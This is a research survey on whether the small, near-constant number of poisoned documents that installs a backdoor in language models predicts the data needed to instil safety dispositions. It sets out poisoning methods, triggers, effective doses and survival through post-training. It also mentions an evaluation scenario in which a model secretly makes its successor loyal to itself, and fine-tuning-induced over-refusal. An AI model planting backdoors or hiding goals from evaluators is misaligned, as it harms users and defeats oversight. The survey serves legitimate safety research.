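# Whether backdoor poisoning doses predict the data needed for broad safety dispositions

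## Backdoors, dispositions and how training data is counted

A large language model learns its behaviour from text, so whoever supplies part of that text can influence the behaviour. In data poisoning, an attacker plants documents in the training data to make the finished model misbehave. Developers add refusals of harmful requests, or stories about AI systems that act well, in the hope of getting a safer model. Both attackers and developers need to know how much text is enough. For one simple kind of attack, there is a fairly precise answer. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 documents are enough, however much clean text surrounds them.

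It is not clear whether the amount of data needed to plant a backdoor predicts the amount needed to instil a broad safety disposition. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic text about well-behaved AI. They cite the poisoning study when they leave for later work the question of "whether fixed data quantities suffice for influencing alignment priors". They use "alignment prior" to mean the distribution over aligned and misaligned behaviours from which a model draws when a prompt casts it in a particular role, such as an AI assistant.

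Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, rely more heavily on the poisoning result. They wrote documents meant to make a model more compassionate towards animals, and anticipate the objection that so little text could never change a frontier model's behaviour. Part of their reply is that the number of poisoned documents needed to install a backdoor did not grow with model size, though they grant that a general behaviour like compassion may need more data. Souly and colleagues are more cautious about their own finding. They studied a narrow set of attacks and leave open whether more complex behaviours require more data. Anthropic, which took part in the study, also limits the claim to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviours.

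### The stages of training

Pretraining is the first stage and by far the largest. It trains the model to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, in a huge general corpus of mostly web pages. The result is a base model, which continues text and does little else. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base completes it with George W. Bush and then continues with loosely related web text. Tülu 3 405B, which has also been through the later stages, answers in two sentences and stops.

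Midtraining continues the base model's training on a smaller, selected mixture of data. According to *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), it usually involves more code, mathematics, synthetic text and question-and-answer data, often longer documents, and a falling learning rate, so that each step changes the model less. The term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025), which notes this, uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning.

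Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Lambert divides it into three methods:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers token by token.
- Preference optimisation works on whole responses. The model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers, so it also gets information about what to avoid.
- In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own attempts at a task and a program rewards those that pass a check, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem. (The older technique of reinforcement learning from human feedback counts, a little confusingly, as preference optimisation.)

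Training stages differ greatly in size. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives token counts for two open models. The Allen Institute for AI trained Olmo 3 7B on 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining, 150 billion in midtraining (including a phase on long documents) and about 45 billion in post-training. For SmolLM3, Hugging Face used 8 trillion, 3.2 trillion and 37.5 billion tokens in the same three stages. Midtraining therefore made up about 2.5% of the base model's tokens in Olmo 3 and nearly 29% in SmolLM3. Knowing that a researcher added safety text "during midtraining" is not enough to work out how much other text it was mixed with.

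### Documents, tokens and shares

Researchers state a dose in documents, in tokens or as a share of the total, and the choice can make the same data seem much larger or smaller. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists the sources in its midtraining mixture. Flashcards made from Reddit posts account for 101 million of the mixture's 236 million documents, or about 43%, but only 5.9% of its tokens, because the average flashcard is under 60 tokens long. High-quality web pages make up about 8% of the documents and 22.5% of the tokens.

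Fine-tuning complicates the count because developers usually train only on the answers, not the questions. Brazilek and Tidmarsh compared a set of documents with a set of question-and-answer pairs, each containing a few thousand items. The documents gave the model 5.12 million relevant tokens. The pairs gave it about 0.19 million, because only the answers counted and they averaged 74 tokens. The two doses therefore differed by a factor of 27 in tokens, although they contained similar numbers of items.

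Poisoning researchers used to measure the dose mostly as a share of the corpus. *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), for example, gives the attacker control over 0.1% of the pretraining data. In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, that would be nearly 6 billion tokens, or about 6 million documents of 1,000 tokens each. Anthropic objects that so much poisoned text would probably never exist.

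Two hypotheses about scale follow from the two ways of counting. Under constant count, the number of documents needed stays the same as the corpus grows, so the share needed shrinks. Under constant share, the number grows in proportion to the corpus. Both are special cases of one formula. Let *N* be the number of documents needed and *T* the size of the corpus in tokens, and suppose that

*N* = *k* × *T*^*a*

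where *k* depends on the behaviour in question. Constant count means *a* = 0 and constant share means *a* = 1. Nothing forces *a* to be either. If it were 0.5, a corpus a hundred times larger would call for ten times as many documents, which is much better for the developer than constant share but still a growing bill.

Developers who want to improve a model's capabilities tend to think about data as a share of the training set. Ettinger and colleagues consider a source for pretraining only if it could yield enough tokens to make a difference at that scale, and they keep small but valuable sources for midtraining. This is a working rule, not an experiment on dose, but it would have little point if a small, constant number of examples were enough for everything a model learns.

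### A backdoor and a disposition

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model learns from its training data to show only when a trigger is present. The trigger is a string or a context, usually one that is rare in ordinary text. In the simplest example from Souly and colleagues, each poisoned document opens with normal text, followed by the trigger phrase and then random gibberish. A model that has learned the backdoor writes gibberish when the trigger appears in its prompt and writes normally otherwise.

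Researchers usually measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of test prompts on which the attacker's intended behaviour appears. But an attacker also wants that behaviour to appear only with the trigger, so that the model seems normal the rest of the time. For some of their backdoors, Souly and colleagues therefore also test a string that resembles the trigger without matching it. The attack does well on this test if the model behaves normally.

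A safety disposition is a tendency to act safely across many contexts, including ones absent from training. In one test question from Tice and colleagues, for example, the model is designing its own successor. It can give the successor the goals its developers specified, or it can make the successor loyal to the model's own values and hide this from the evaluators. A model with a safety disposition chooses the developers' goals. It also makes the equivalent choice in scenarios about a shutdown or a chance to gain resources, even when nobody has trained it on anything similar.

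A correct answer to one such question is weak evidence of a disposition. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that the same compliant reply could come from a stable representation of the value at stake, a habit tied to signs of an evaluation, a refusal circuit, a shortcut to reward or a deceptive strategy. Its criterion for a real disposition includes the model's internal reasons, which few experiments on training data can inspect. *EigenBench* (2025) treats dispositions as measurable behavioural tendencies that persist across prompts. It gives several models the same set of personas and estimates how much of the variation in their scores comes from the model and how much from the persona. Experiments on dose mostly have to rely on behavioural tests of this kind, so the range of contexts they cover is very important.

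A safety disposition has to meet three requirements that a simple backdoor does not. The first is that it must generalise. Brazilek and Tidmarsh test compassion with questions such as how a city might relocate a colony of urban foxes. The question does not mention welfare, but a good answer raises the possible harm to the foxes. A disposition can also generalise too far, as in over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests along with harmful ones. More safety text of the wrong kind could make over-refusal worse.

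Data meant to teach a disposition also competes with contrary text, meaning training data that teaches a different response in the same context. Almost nothing in a corpus follows a rare trigger except the poison, whereas text about AI is common. Tice and colleagues' blocklist for general discussion of AI and unfavourable mentions of other non-human intelligences flagged 9.3% of their pretraining data. Much of that text is presumably neutral, but it shares a context with any safety text about AI.

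Post-training can also weaken a safety disposition, because it consists largely of ordinary requests, the situations in which the disposition should show. Those requests seldom contain a backdoor's trigger. An attacker would want the backdoor to survive post-training too, but Souly and colleagues did not put their pretrained models through realistic post-training, so their figure of 250 documents does not include that condition.

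Some differences between backdoors and dispositions may reduce the amount of data a disposition needs. Brazilek and Tidmarsh argue that compassion conflicts less with standard fine-tuning than gibberish does, provided the training text encourages reasoning and subtlety. If they are right, the rest of the training data reinforces some dispositions but not backdoors. How much this matters probably varies by disposition.

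### What "predict" could mean

The boldest reading is that a few hundred documents would install a safety disposition, just as they install a backdoor. In the formula above, *a* would be 0 and *k* would be about the same for both. Supporting this reading would require training runs, at several model sizes, in which a few hundred safety documents change behaviour in unfamiliar contexts and the change persists after post-training. A careful experiment in which several hundred documents fail and many thousands succeed would be strong evidence against it.

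It is harder to say what dose suffices for a disposition than for a backdoor. A model that answers a trigger with gibberish has fairly clearly acquired the backdoor, but a disposition comes in degrees. One dose might halve the rate of bad choices and another might cut it by 90%. Researchers have to choose an acceptable score before they can say what dose is enough, and two studies with different thresholds could report very different doses for the same underlying effect.

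On a weaker reading, a disposition takes a different number of documents than a backdoor, perhaps 10,000 or 10 million, but that number still does not change as the corpus grows. Tice and colleagues ask whether this is true, and Brazilek and Tidmarsh need only this weaker claim for their reply. Testing it would require holding the number of safety documents fixed, varying the amount of other text, and checking whether the effect stays the same. Model size needs separate treatment because developers normally enlarge the model and the corpus together. Larger models can learn from fewer examples, so a constant count might reflect two opposite effects that cancel out.

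*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) varies the amount of alignment text in midtraining from 1 million to 1 billion tokens in three base models. It always mixes the alignment text with an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text, so alignment text makes up half of the midtraining data at every dose. This design can show how the effect grows with the dose and whether the dose-response curve shifts between models, but not what happens when the same dose is mixed with ten times as much other text.

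On the most modest reading, the backdoor dose is a lower bound, so a disposition needs at least that much data and possibly far more. This could be true whether the required dose is a constant number of examples, a constant share of the training data or anything in between. Comparisons would support this reading if a disposition always needed a larger dose than a backdoor trained into the same model at the same stage.

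I think the lower bound still needs testing, even though the three demands make it plausible, because a base model has already been trained on a great deal of text about honest and considerate behaviour before anyone adds safety text. A small set of examples might only have to select something the model can already do, whereas a backdoor requires it to learn an arbitrary link between a string and gibberish from scratch. A single disposition that reliably takes hold with fewer documents than a comparable backdoor, and passes a test in unfamiliar contexts, would refute the lower bound. Even if the bound holds, a minimum of 250 documents excludes very little in practice, because the open fine-tuning mixture that Tice and colleagues used already contains 150,000 safety examples.

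## The finding that about 250 documents install a backdoor

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues, a group from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Oxford, tested whether an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data or only a fixed number of documents. The earlier experiments in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* could not settle this because they trained models of every size on the same number of tokens, but developers usually train larger models on more text. The largest model in the new study had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens. Souly and colleagues installed a backdoor in it with 250 documents, whereas an attacker who needed the 0.1% share from the earlier work would have to supply 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length.

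### The pretraining runs

For their main experiment, Souly and colleagues trained models from scratch at four sizes: 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter. (Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Twenty tokens for each is the "Chinchilla-optimal" ratio, an estimate of how to get the best model from a fixed computing budget.)

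They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through this text. With four model sizes, this gave 12 combinations. They added 12 more by training the 600M and 2B models on half and on twice the usual amount of text, which changed the size of the corpus but not the model. They ran each combination three times, changing only the random seed, which produced 72 models.

The experiments used the gibberish backdoor because it can be measured in a base model. Many other backdoors, such as one that makes a model write insecure code, can be measured only after the model is fine-tuned for the task.

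The test used 300 excerpts of ordinary text. Each model continued every excerpt with and without the trigger, and the researchers compared the average perplexity of the two sets of continuations. Perplexity measures how hard a text's tokens are to predict, so fluent text scores low and gibberish scores very high. A perplexity of 50 means that the tokens were on average about as hard to predict as a draw from 50 equally likely options. Souly and colleagues counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was noticeably garbled at that point. This measure is an average over all the excerpts, so it isn't directly comparable with the attack success rates in their other experiments, which are the share of prompts on which the attack worked.

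The attack failed at every model size with 100 documents but worked at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the 600M model's 12 billion training tokens and 0.00016% of the 13B model's 260 billion.

| Model | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents that would match the 600M model's share | Final rise in perplexity with 250 documents |
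|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600M | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 | about 240 |
| 2B | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 830 | about 410–520 |
| 7B | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 | about 400–500 |
| 13B | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 | about 400–500 |

The 600M model was the hardest to poison, even though the poison in its corpus was nearly 22 times as concentrated as in the 13B model's. It should have been the easiest if the share of poison decided the outcome. In Anthropic's charts of the 250-document runs, the 600M model's output began to break down about three quarters of the way through training, after roughly 190 poisoned documents. The 7B and 13B models began to break down a little past the halfway point, after about 140 to 150. With 500 documents, the differences nearly disappeared, and all four sizes ended with a rise in perplexity of between about 355 and 460.

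### How much the required dose could still vary

A dose that works at every corpus size could still be far more than a small corpus needs and only just enough for a large one, so its success doesn't prove that the requirement is constant. The failures at 100 documents place the requirement between 100 and 250 at every size. Within that range, it could have grown from just over 100 documents at 12 billion tokens to just under 250 at 260 billion, which would make *a* about 0.3 in the formula *N* = *k* × *T*^*a*. The pass-or-fail results therefore rule out constant share, where *a* is 1, but not slow growth.

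Anthropic's learning curves plot perplexity against the number of poisoned documents a model has seen so far. Perplexity rises sharply after about 150 to 250 documents in the 600M model, 100 to 200 in the 2B model and 100 to 125 in the two largest. If anything, the number falls as model and corpus grow together. In the 600M and 2B models, it is also about the same whether the corpus is half, equal to or twice the usual size. This comparison isolates the effect of corpus size better because the model stays the same, but it covers only a fourfold range.

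The narrow range matters because developers now train small models on far more text per parameter than the Chinchilla ratio. Olmo 3 7B was pretrained on about 850 tokens per parameter, while the highest ratio in the 72 runs was 40. It would not be very surprising if 250 documents still worked at 850, but none of the runs tested a ratio that high.

An older experiment with images shows that a dose that seems constant can become too small as the training set grows. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) studied contrastive models, which learn to match images with their captions. Their backdoor was a small patch that made the model misclassify any image carrying it. They kept the model fixed and varied the training set from 50,000 to 3 million examples, training eight models for each result. With 300 poisoned examples, the backdoor was about equally strong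 at every size, although the poisoned share fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75, it was just as strong up to a million examples but weaker at two and three million.

Carlini and Terzis conclude that there seems to be a threshold number of poisoned examples above which the dataset can grow without weakening the attack. But 75 poisoned examples were enough in a dataset of one million and too few in a dataset of three million, so the threshold must have risen. Someone who tested no dose other than 300 would have missed this. Likewise, 250 documents could turn out to be too few in a corpus much larger than 260 billion tokens.

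### Language switching and the make-up of batches

Souly and colleagues checked their result on another behaviour using Pythia 6.9B, an open model with published checkpoints from many points in its training. They resumed training from the halfway checkpoint and taught the model to switch from English to German after a trigger. For this experiment, they did not use a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests, which would have been closer to a real attack, because a base model continues harmful text anyway and they would have had nothing to measure before post-training. Language switching is also more demanding than producing gibberish, because the model has to change its output in a particular way.

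Here the attack success rate was the share of triggered prompts on which the model changed language. The poisoned share of the training data ranged from 0.1% to 5% across runs. Runs that had processed the same number of poisoned examples had similar success rates, even when one had processed about 50 times as much clean text as another.

In another test, they took Pythia checkpoints from about a quarter of the way through training, from halfway and from almost the end, and trained each at the same learning rate on batches containing only poison. Each checkpoint reached a high success rate after four batches, so a fourfold difference in the amount of clean text already seen had no visible effect.

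Those four batches also show that 250 poisoned examples are not always enough. At 1,024 sequences per batch, they contain about 4,100 poisoned examples, more than 16 times the dose that installed the gibberish backdoor. Part of the gap may come from the difference in behaviour, but the density of poisoned examples in each batch probably matters too. When Souly and colleagues poisoned 10%, 25% or 50% of a batch, the denser batches required more poisoned examples to reach the same success rate.

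Souly and colleagues hypothesize that the model needs a certain number of sequential gradient steps on poisoned data. A gradient step is one update of the model's weights, and training makes one update per batch. A batch with 10% poison uses about 100 poisoned examples for one step, while a batch with 50% uses about 500. If they are right, most of the additional poisoned examples in the denser batch are wasted. They leave the hypothesis for further work, and they saw the effect only when each batch held many poisoned examples.

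In the 72 pretraining runs, 250 documents were spread over billions of tokens, so nearly every poisoned document presumably had a batch to itself. The number of poisoned documents was therefore almost the same as the number of poisoned steps, and the runs don't show which of the two has to stay constant. They also don't show whether documents or tokens matter, because the documents had the same average length throughout. If the number of poisoned steps is what matters, and the same holds for safety text, a developer who packed that text densely into a short stage of training would get fewer useful updates than one who spread the same documents out.

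### Fine-tuning with up to 100,000 clean examples

The fine-tuning experiments used a backdoor that bears more directly on safety. Souly and colleagues trained Meta's assistant model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. When they raised the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. One model, trained on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that included the trigger. It complied with 7% of those that included a similar-looking string instead, and with none of those that included neither.

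These experiments increased the amount of harmless instruction data but kept the number of ordinary refusals equal to the number of poisoned examples. The result therefore doesn't show that a fixed dose still works as the amount of contrary text grows.

The same pattern appeared in GPT-3.5-Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. It needed more poisoned examples than Llama to comply with harmful requests, and they could not find out why because OpenAI does not publish how the service works. They tested a backdoor that made the model switch to German, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three, the success rate passed 80% between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, which is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1% of the largest.

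Souly and colleagues also searched for a formula that fits these results. If *n* is the size of the dataset and *p* the number of poisoned examples, the success rate of the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-Turbo is roughly

success rate = (2 / *n*)^(0.9^*p*)

As *p* rises, the exponent 0.9^*p* shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches 100%. A larger *n* lowers the success rate only slightly, so the *p* needed for a fixed success rate grows very slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of *n*. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples would raise the *p* needed for 80% success by about 17%. In the power law for *N*, that corresponds to an *a* of roughly 0.03 over this range. The formula they found for the Pythia runs did not include the size of the dataset. They warn that many other functions would fit about as well, so these formulas are not a safe basis for extrapolating to trillions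 of tokens.

The settings of the training run made a much bigger difference than the amount of clean data. Lowering the learning rate multiplier for GPT-3.5-Turbo from 16 to 1 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. Order also mattered in Llama, where the attack worked best when the poison was mixed evenly into the clean data. When all the poison came first, later clean data could remove the backdoor almost completely. Poison at the very end worked if there were at least 100 examples, but much less well when the learning rate fell towards the end of training, as it usually does. So even if *a* is close to zero, *k* can vary several-fold between two runs on the same model. It would be a mistake to apply the figure of 250 to a different training set-up, let alone a different behaviour.

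Fine-tuning also unintentionally made the Llama models refuse more harmless questions. On a sample of 100 questions from XSTest, which measures over-refusal using harmless questions that sound harmful, the original model refused 6%. A model fine-tuned on 1,000 unpoisoned examples refused 29%, and the model with 100 poisoned examples refused 39%. A thousand fine-tuning examples were therefore enough to shift a fairly general tendency, though in an unwanted direction. The experiment was not designed to find out which examples were responsible.

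### How clean text weakens or strengthens a backdoor

A backdoor can fade when training continues on clean text alone. Souly and colleagues trained their poisoned Pythia models for at least 1,700 further steps without any poison, and the success rate fell slowly from nearly 100%. In the model that they had poisoned just before the end of its pretraining, the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each further drop took longer than the one before. Models that had started with the same success rate lost it at different speeds, depending on how the poison had been spread across batches, but three such comparisons were too few to establish a pattern. (Examples that directly contradict the backdoor work much faster. About 100 German questions with English answers cut the success rate in GPT-3.5-Turbo to below 30%.)

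Souly and colleagues think a larger corpus doesn't need more poison because larger models are more sample-efficient, which offsets the dilution by clean text. Carlini and Terzis's work on images gives this some support. A model with 1 million parameters never learned their backdoor, one with 5 million learned it in some runs, and one with 30 million learned it every time.

However, the experiments that kept the model fixed suggest that dilution is weak. A hundredfold increase in fine-tuning data had little effect on the dose needed to poison Llama or GPT-3.5-Turbo. Weak dilution may explain why the 600M model was the hardest to poison, since larger models' greater efficiency would then give them a net advantage. If so, the experiments have not seriously tested whether that efficiency can offset strong dilution. If other text strongly diluted some behaviour, the efficiency of larger models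 might not make up for it, and the required dose would grow with the corpus.

The strength of a backdoor also depends on what the clean data contains. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found several cases in which clean data makes a backdoor stronger. In one, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 poisoned examples containing outdated bird names. When asked unrelated questions with the trigger, the model took on a 19th-century persona in only 8.1% of its answers. Adding 20,000 clean examples with the same kind of question and modern bird names raised the figure to 71.9%, while the persona stayed rare without the trigger.

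Clarke and colleagues suggest that if every example has both the trigger and the odd answer, the model can learn to give the odd answer whenever it does the task, with or without the trigger. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger help it learn to give the odd answer only when the trigger is present. Unrelated instruction data doesn't provide this contrast, and in their experiments it weakened the backdoor effect instead.

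The number of poisoned examples still mattered. A second model, Gemma-3-4b-it, adopted the persona in 77.3% of triggered answers after training on 600 poisoned examples mixed with clean ones, but in 7.7% after training on a dataset of the same size with 100 poisoned examples. So the backdoor needed a minimum number of poisoned examples in this setting, but that number depended on the clean data. Souly and colleagues' finding that it barely depends on clean data is best read as applying to clean text that has little to do with the trigger, as is true of almost all text in a pretraining corpus.

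### Whether the dose grows with the behaviour

Souly and colleagues' experiments leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data. For safety dispositions, this is their main gap apart from the lack of realistic post-training. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers had found it harder to backdoor code or bypass safety guardrails than to produce gibberish. In the Llama experiments, the number of poisoned examples needed to bypass refusals was constant, but this was shown only in fine-tuning, with a model that could already follow instructions.

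Carlini and Terzis's experiments tested both a narrow behaviour and a broader one. In a dataset of 3 million images, three poisoned examples gave a 40% chance that the model would misclassify one particular image as the attacker wished. A backdoor that worked on *any* image carrying the attacker's patch took about 300 examples to reach a 50% success rate. The broader behaviour therefore needed roughly a hundred times as many poisoned examples, although it was still extremely narrow compared with a disposition such as honesty.

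Language models offer some evidence in the same direction. In 161 fine-tuning runs, *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of poisoned examples, rather than their share of the data, determined whether a more complex backdoor took hold, but that this backdoor needed at least 750 examples. Comparisons between studies are rough because the learning rate alone can greatly change the required dose. They also concern *k*, not *a*, so the higher dose could still stay constant as the corpus grows.

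There may be no threshold for outcomes that are not tied to a trigger. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a controlled share of the pretraining tokens and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The damage grew approximately as a power of the corrupted share. They compared models trained on about the same number of tokens, so doubling the share also doubled the number of corrupted tokens, and the result does not settle which of the two matters. Random corruption is also a poor stand-in for text that teaches a consistent lesson.

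But general quality declined gradually as the dose rose, whereas the gibberish backdoor went from almost no effect to nearly its full strength within one or two hundred documents. If a safety disposition also responds gradually to data, researchers would need to measure how much each additional amount of text improves behaviour, rather than how many documents install the disposition.

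## How much poison a backdoor needs to survive later training

A backdoor planted during pretraining is useful to an attacker only if it still works in the finished assistant. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their 250-document backdoor did. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed a more complex backdoor from pretraining through post-training. They found no sign of it after post-training in any of the five models trained on 250 poisoned documents. With about 500,000 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked very well for one trigger and poorly for another.

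### From a poisoned base model to an agent

Hu and colleagues pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. In the main experiments, poison made up 0.1% of the corpus, or roughly 500,000 documents of about 200 tokens each. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The three stages were supervised fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples, preference optimisation on 9,369 pairs of answers to safety-related prompts, and reinforcement learning on 200 tasks that a program could check.

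The backdoor made the agent take one fixed, harmful action. Hu and colleagues tried two triggers. The rare trigger was a string that does not occur in ordinary text, and the common trigger was a family of ordinary strings that could appear in a user's request. For each trigger, they wrote about 1,000 test requests and had the model answer each one 32 times. The table gives the results after all three stages, averaged over three training runs.

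| Model | Trigger | Requests with at least one success in 32 tries | Lowest and highest of three runs | Success rate per try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | common | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% | 0.7% |
| 1.7B | common | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% | 10.9% |
| 4B | common | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% | 50.9% |
| 0.6B | rare | 2.1% | 0.0–3.6% | 0.1% |
| 1.7B | rare | 4.0% | 0.3–9.4% | 0.4% |
| 4B | rare | 10.5% | 3.8–20.0% | 1.8% |

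The models Hu and colleagues trained without poison never took the harmful action. The poisoned models took it in at most 0.06% of tries without the trigger, and did as well as the clean models on ordinary tests of ability.

The common trigger worked much better than the rare one, which is a little surprising because clean text should dilute an ordinary string more than a rare one. But the two triggers came with different kinds of request, and the harmful action may have fitted one kind better, so the gap is weak evidence about the triggers themselves.

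### What the 32-try measure counts

Hu and colleagues count a request as a success for the attacker if the model takes the harmful action in at least one of 32 tries. They argue that this suits a deployed agent, which will meet the trigger many times, while the attacker needs it to work only once. This measure also produces much higher success rates than a single try would. If a model took the harmful action in 2% of tries, and the tries were independent, about 48% of requests would count as successes.

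In practice the tries are not independent. The 4B model with the rare trigger succeeded in 1.8% of tries but on only 10.5% of requests, because its successes were concentrated on a small set of requests where about one try in six worked. The per-request rate is still nearly six times the single-try rate here, compared with less than twice for the common trigger, so it exaggerates the strength of weak backdoors most.

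Most other experiments measure attack success with one answer per prompt, so their rates are most fairly compared with 50.9% and 1.8%, not with the 32-try figures of 92.7% and 10.5%. The 32-try measure would be nearly useless for a safety disposition, because a developer wants the model to act safely every time, not just once in 32 tries.

### Doses below 0.1%

Hu and colleagues also tried smaller doses, with a single training run for each. The next table gives their results for the rare trigger after post-training, again counting any success in 32 tries. All the models were trained on about 25 tokens per parameter, so the larger models had larger training corpora.

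| Model | Corpus | Poisoned documents | Share of corpus | Success in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 100 billion tokens | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |
| 4B | 100 billion tokens | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 4B | 100 billion tokens | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 1.7B | 40 billion tokens | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 1.7B | 40 billion tokens | 250 | 0.0001% | 0.0% |
| 0.6B | 15 billion tokens | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
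| 0.6B | 15 billion tokens | 2,500 | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 0.6B | 15 billion tokens | 250 | 0.0003% | 0.0% |

The claim that the backdoor survives at a dose of 0.0005% is based on the result for 2,500 documents, where the model took the action on 1.4% of requests and 0.07% of individual tries. The same model never took the action without the trigger, so the effect seems real, but an attacker could not rely on it. Oddly, 2,500 documents worked slightly better than 50,000, which Hu and colleagues attribute to noise.

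With the common trigger, a dose of 250 documents left no surviving backdoor in models of any size, and 2,500 left none in the two smaller models. Hu and colleagues tested no dose between those and the full 0.1%. The dose this backdoor needs to survive in the 4B model could therefore be anywhere between 250 and 500,000 documents, a 2,000-fold range.

These runs do not help decide between constant count and constant share. With 50,000 documents, success was 0.6% in the smallest model, 20.8% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest, and neither hypothesis predicts this pattern. Chance could easily explain it. The 1.7B model did better with 50,000 documents than any of the three 1.7B models that trained on ten times as many, although those also saw more clean text. It would take several runs at each dose to show how the required number of documents changes with the corpus.

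Document length complicates the comparison with Souly and colleagues. Their 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens, whereas 250 of Hu and colleagues' documents contain only about 50,000. Hu and colleagues' run with 2,500 documents is the closest match by token count, at about 500,000, but it left a barely detectable backdoor. A similar amount of text reliably produced gibberish in Souly and colleagues' base models.

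### Whether post-training removed the backdoor

A score of zero after post-training could mean that 250 documents installed this backdoor and it then faded, or that it never formed. The experiments do not show which, because Hu and colleagues' test works badly on base models. With the full dose and the common trigger, the three 4B base models scored from 1.3% to 85.0%, but all three scored above 83% after supervised fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues explain that a base model has not yet learned the conversation format that the test uses, so the test can miss a backdoor that is present.

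Once the backdoor had appeared, later training stages changed its success rate little. In the 4B models, the success rate with the common trigger was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference optimisation and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. With the rare trigger, it was 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5% after the same three stages.

However, this post-training was fairly light. The five passes over the fine-tuning data would have totaled less than 3 billion tokens even if every example had filled the 4,096-token limit, compared with about 45 billion for all of Olmo 3 7B's post-training. There was also no midtraining stage, and Hu and colleagues say it is unknown how poison would fare in one. A backdoor might need a larger dose to survive a commercial developer's full pipeline.

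### Larger models kept more of the backdoor

At a dose of 0.1%, success rose with model size for both triggers. Every model trained on the same number of tokens with the same share of poison, so the difference comes from the model, not the dose. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. Larger models may also learn the association better in the first place, but this is hard to check because the base models' scores are unreliable.

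Hu and colleagues expect the far larger frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. They are extrapolating from three model sizes, though their expectation fits the earlier finding that larger models learn from fewer examples. If safety text worked the same way, experiments on small models would overestimate the dose a large model needs.

### Stating a rule and demonstrating it

The results above come from documents that stated the link between trigger and action. Hu and colleagues also trained models on the same dose of documents that demonstrated the link by showing an assistant responding to the trigger. After post-training, the 4B models trained on demonstrations scored 3.2% with the common trigger, compared with 92.7% for those trained on statements. With the rare trigger, the scores were 0.0% and 10.5%. Whether 100 million tokens was enough therefore depended on whether the documents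 stated the link or demonstrated it.

Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may teach a pattern of response that clean conversations in post-training easily overwrite, while statements may give the model something closer to a belief. Clean post-training teaches the model how to act as an agent but never contradicts the belief, so the belief can still influence the model's actions.

This is plausible, but the experiment does not test it directly. The demonstrations scored close to zero at every stage, including the first measurement after pretraining. The models may have learned the pattern and then lost it, or may never have connected the demonstrations with the format the finished agent uses. The result still matters for safety text because alignment documents can also state principles or show a model following them, and the two kinds may need very different doses.

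Hu and colleagues limit their conclusions to fixed strings. The common trigger did generalise a little. After fine-tuning, the 4B models scored 92.0% on strings from the family that were absent from the poison, and 92.2% on strings that were in it. But the action was always the same. They leave open whether a behaviour that adapts to its situation, as a safety disposition must, would last as well.

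### Earlier pretraining experiments

Two years earlier, *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* tested four simpler attacks in models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison for one of the attacks, and then went through supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation. Three attacks still had a measurable effect afterwards. Two were backdoors, one that made models output gibberish and one that made them repeat the user's prompt. The third had no trigger and made models favour one option in particular comparisons, such as one printer brand over another.

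The fourth attack, a backdoor for complying with harmful requests, did not consistently make the finished models less safe. Its trigger often made them incoherent, though, so some effect of the poisoning survived later training. The models may have had too little pretraining to learn to answer such requests coherently, in which case safety training was not the only reason the attack failed.

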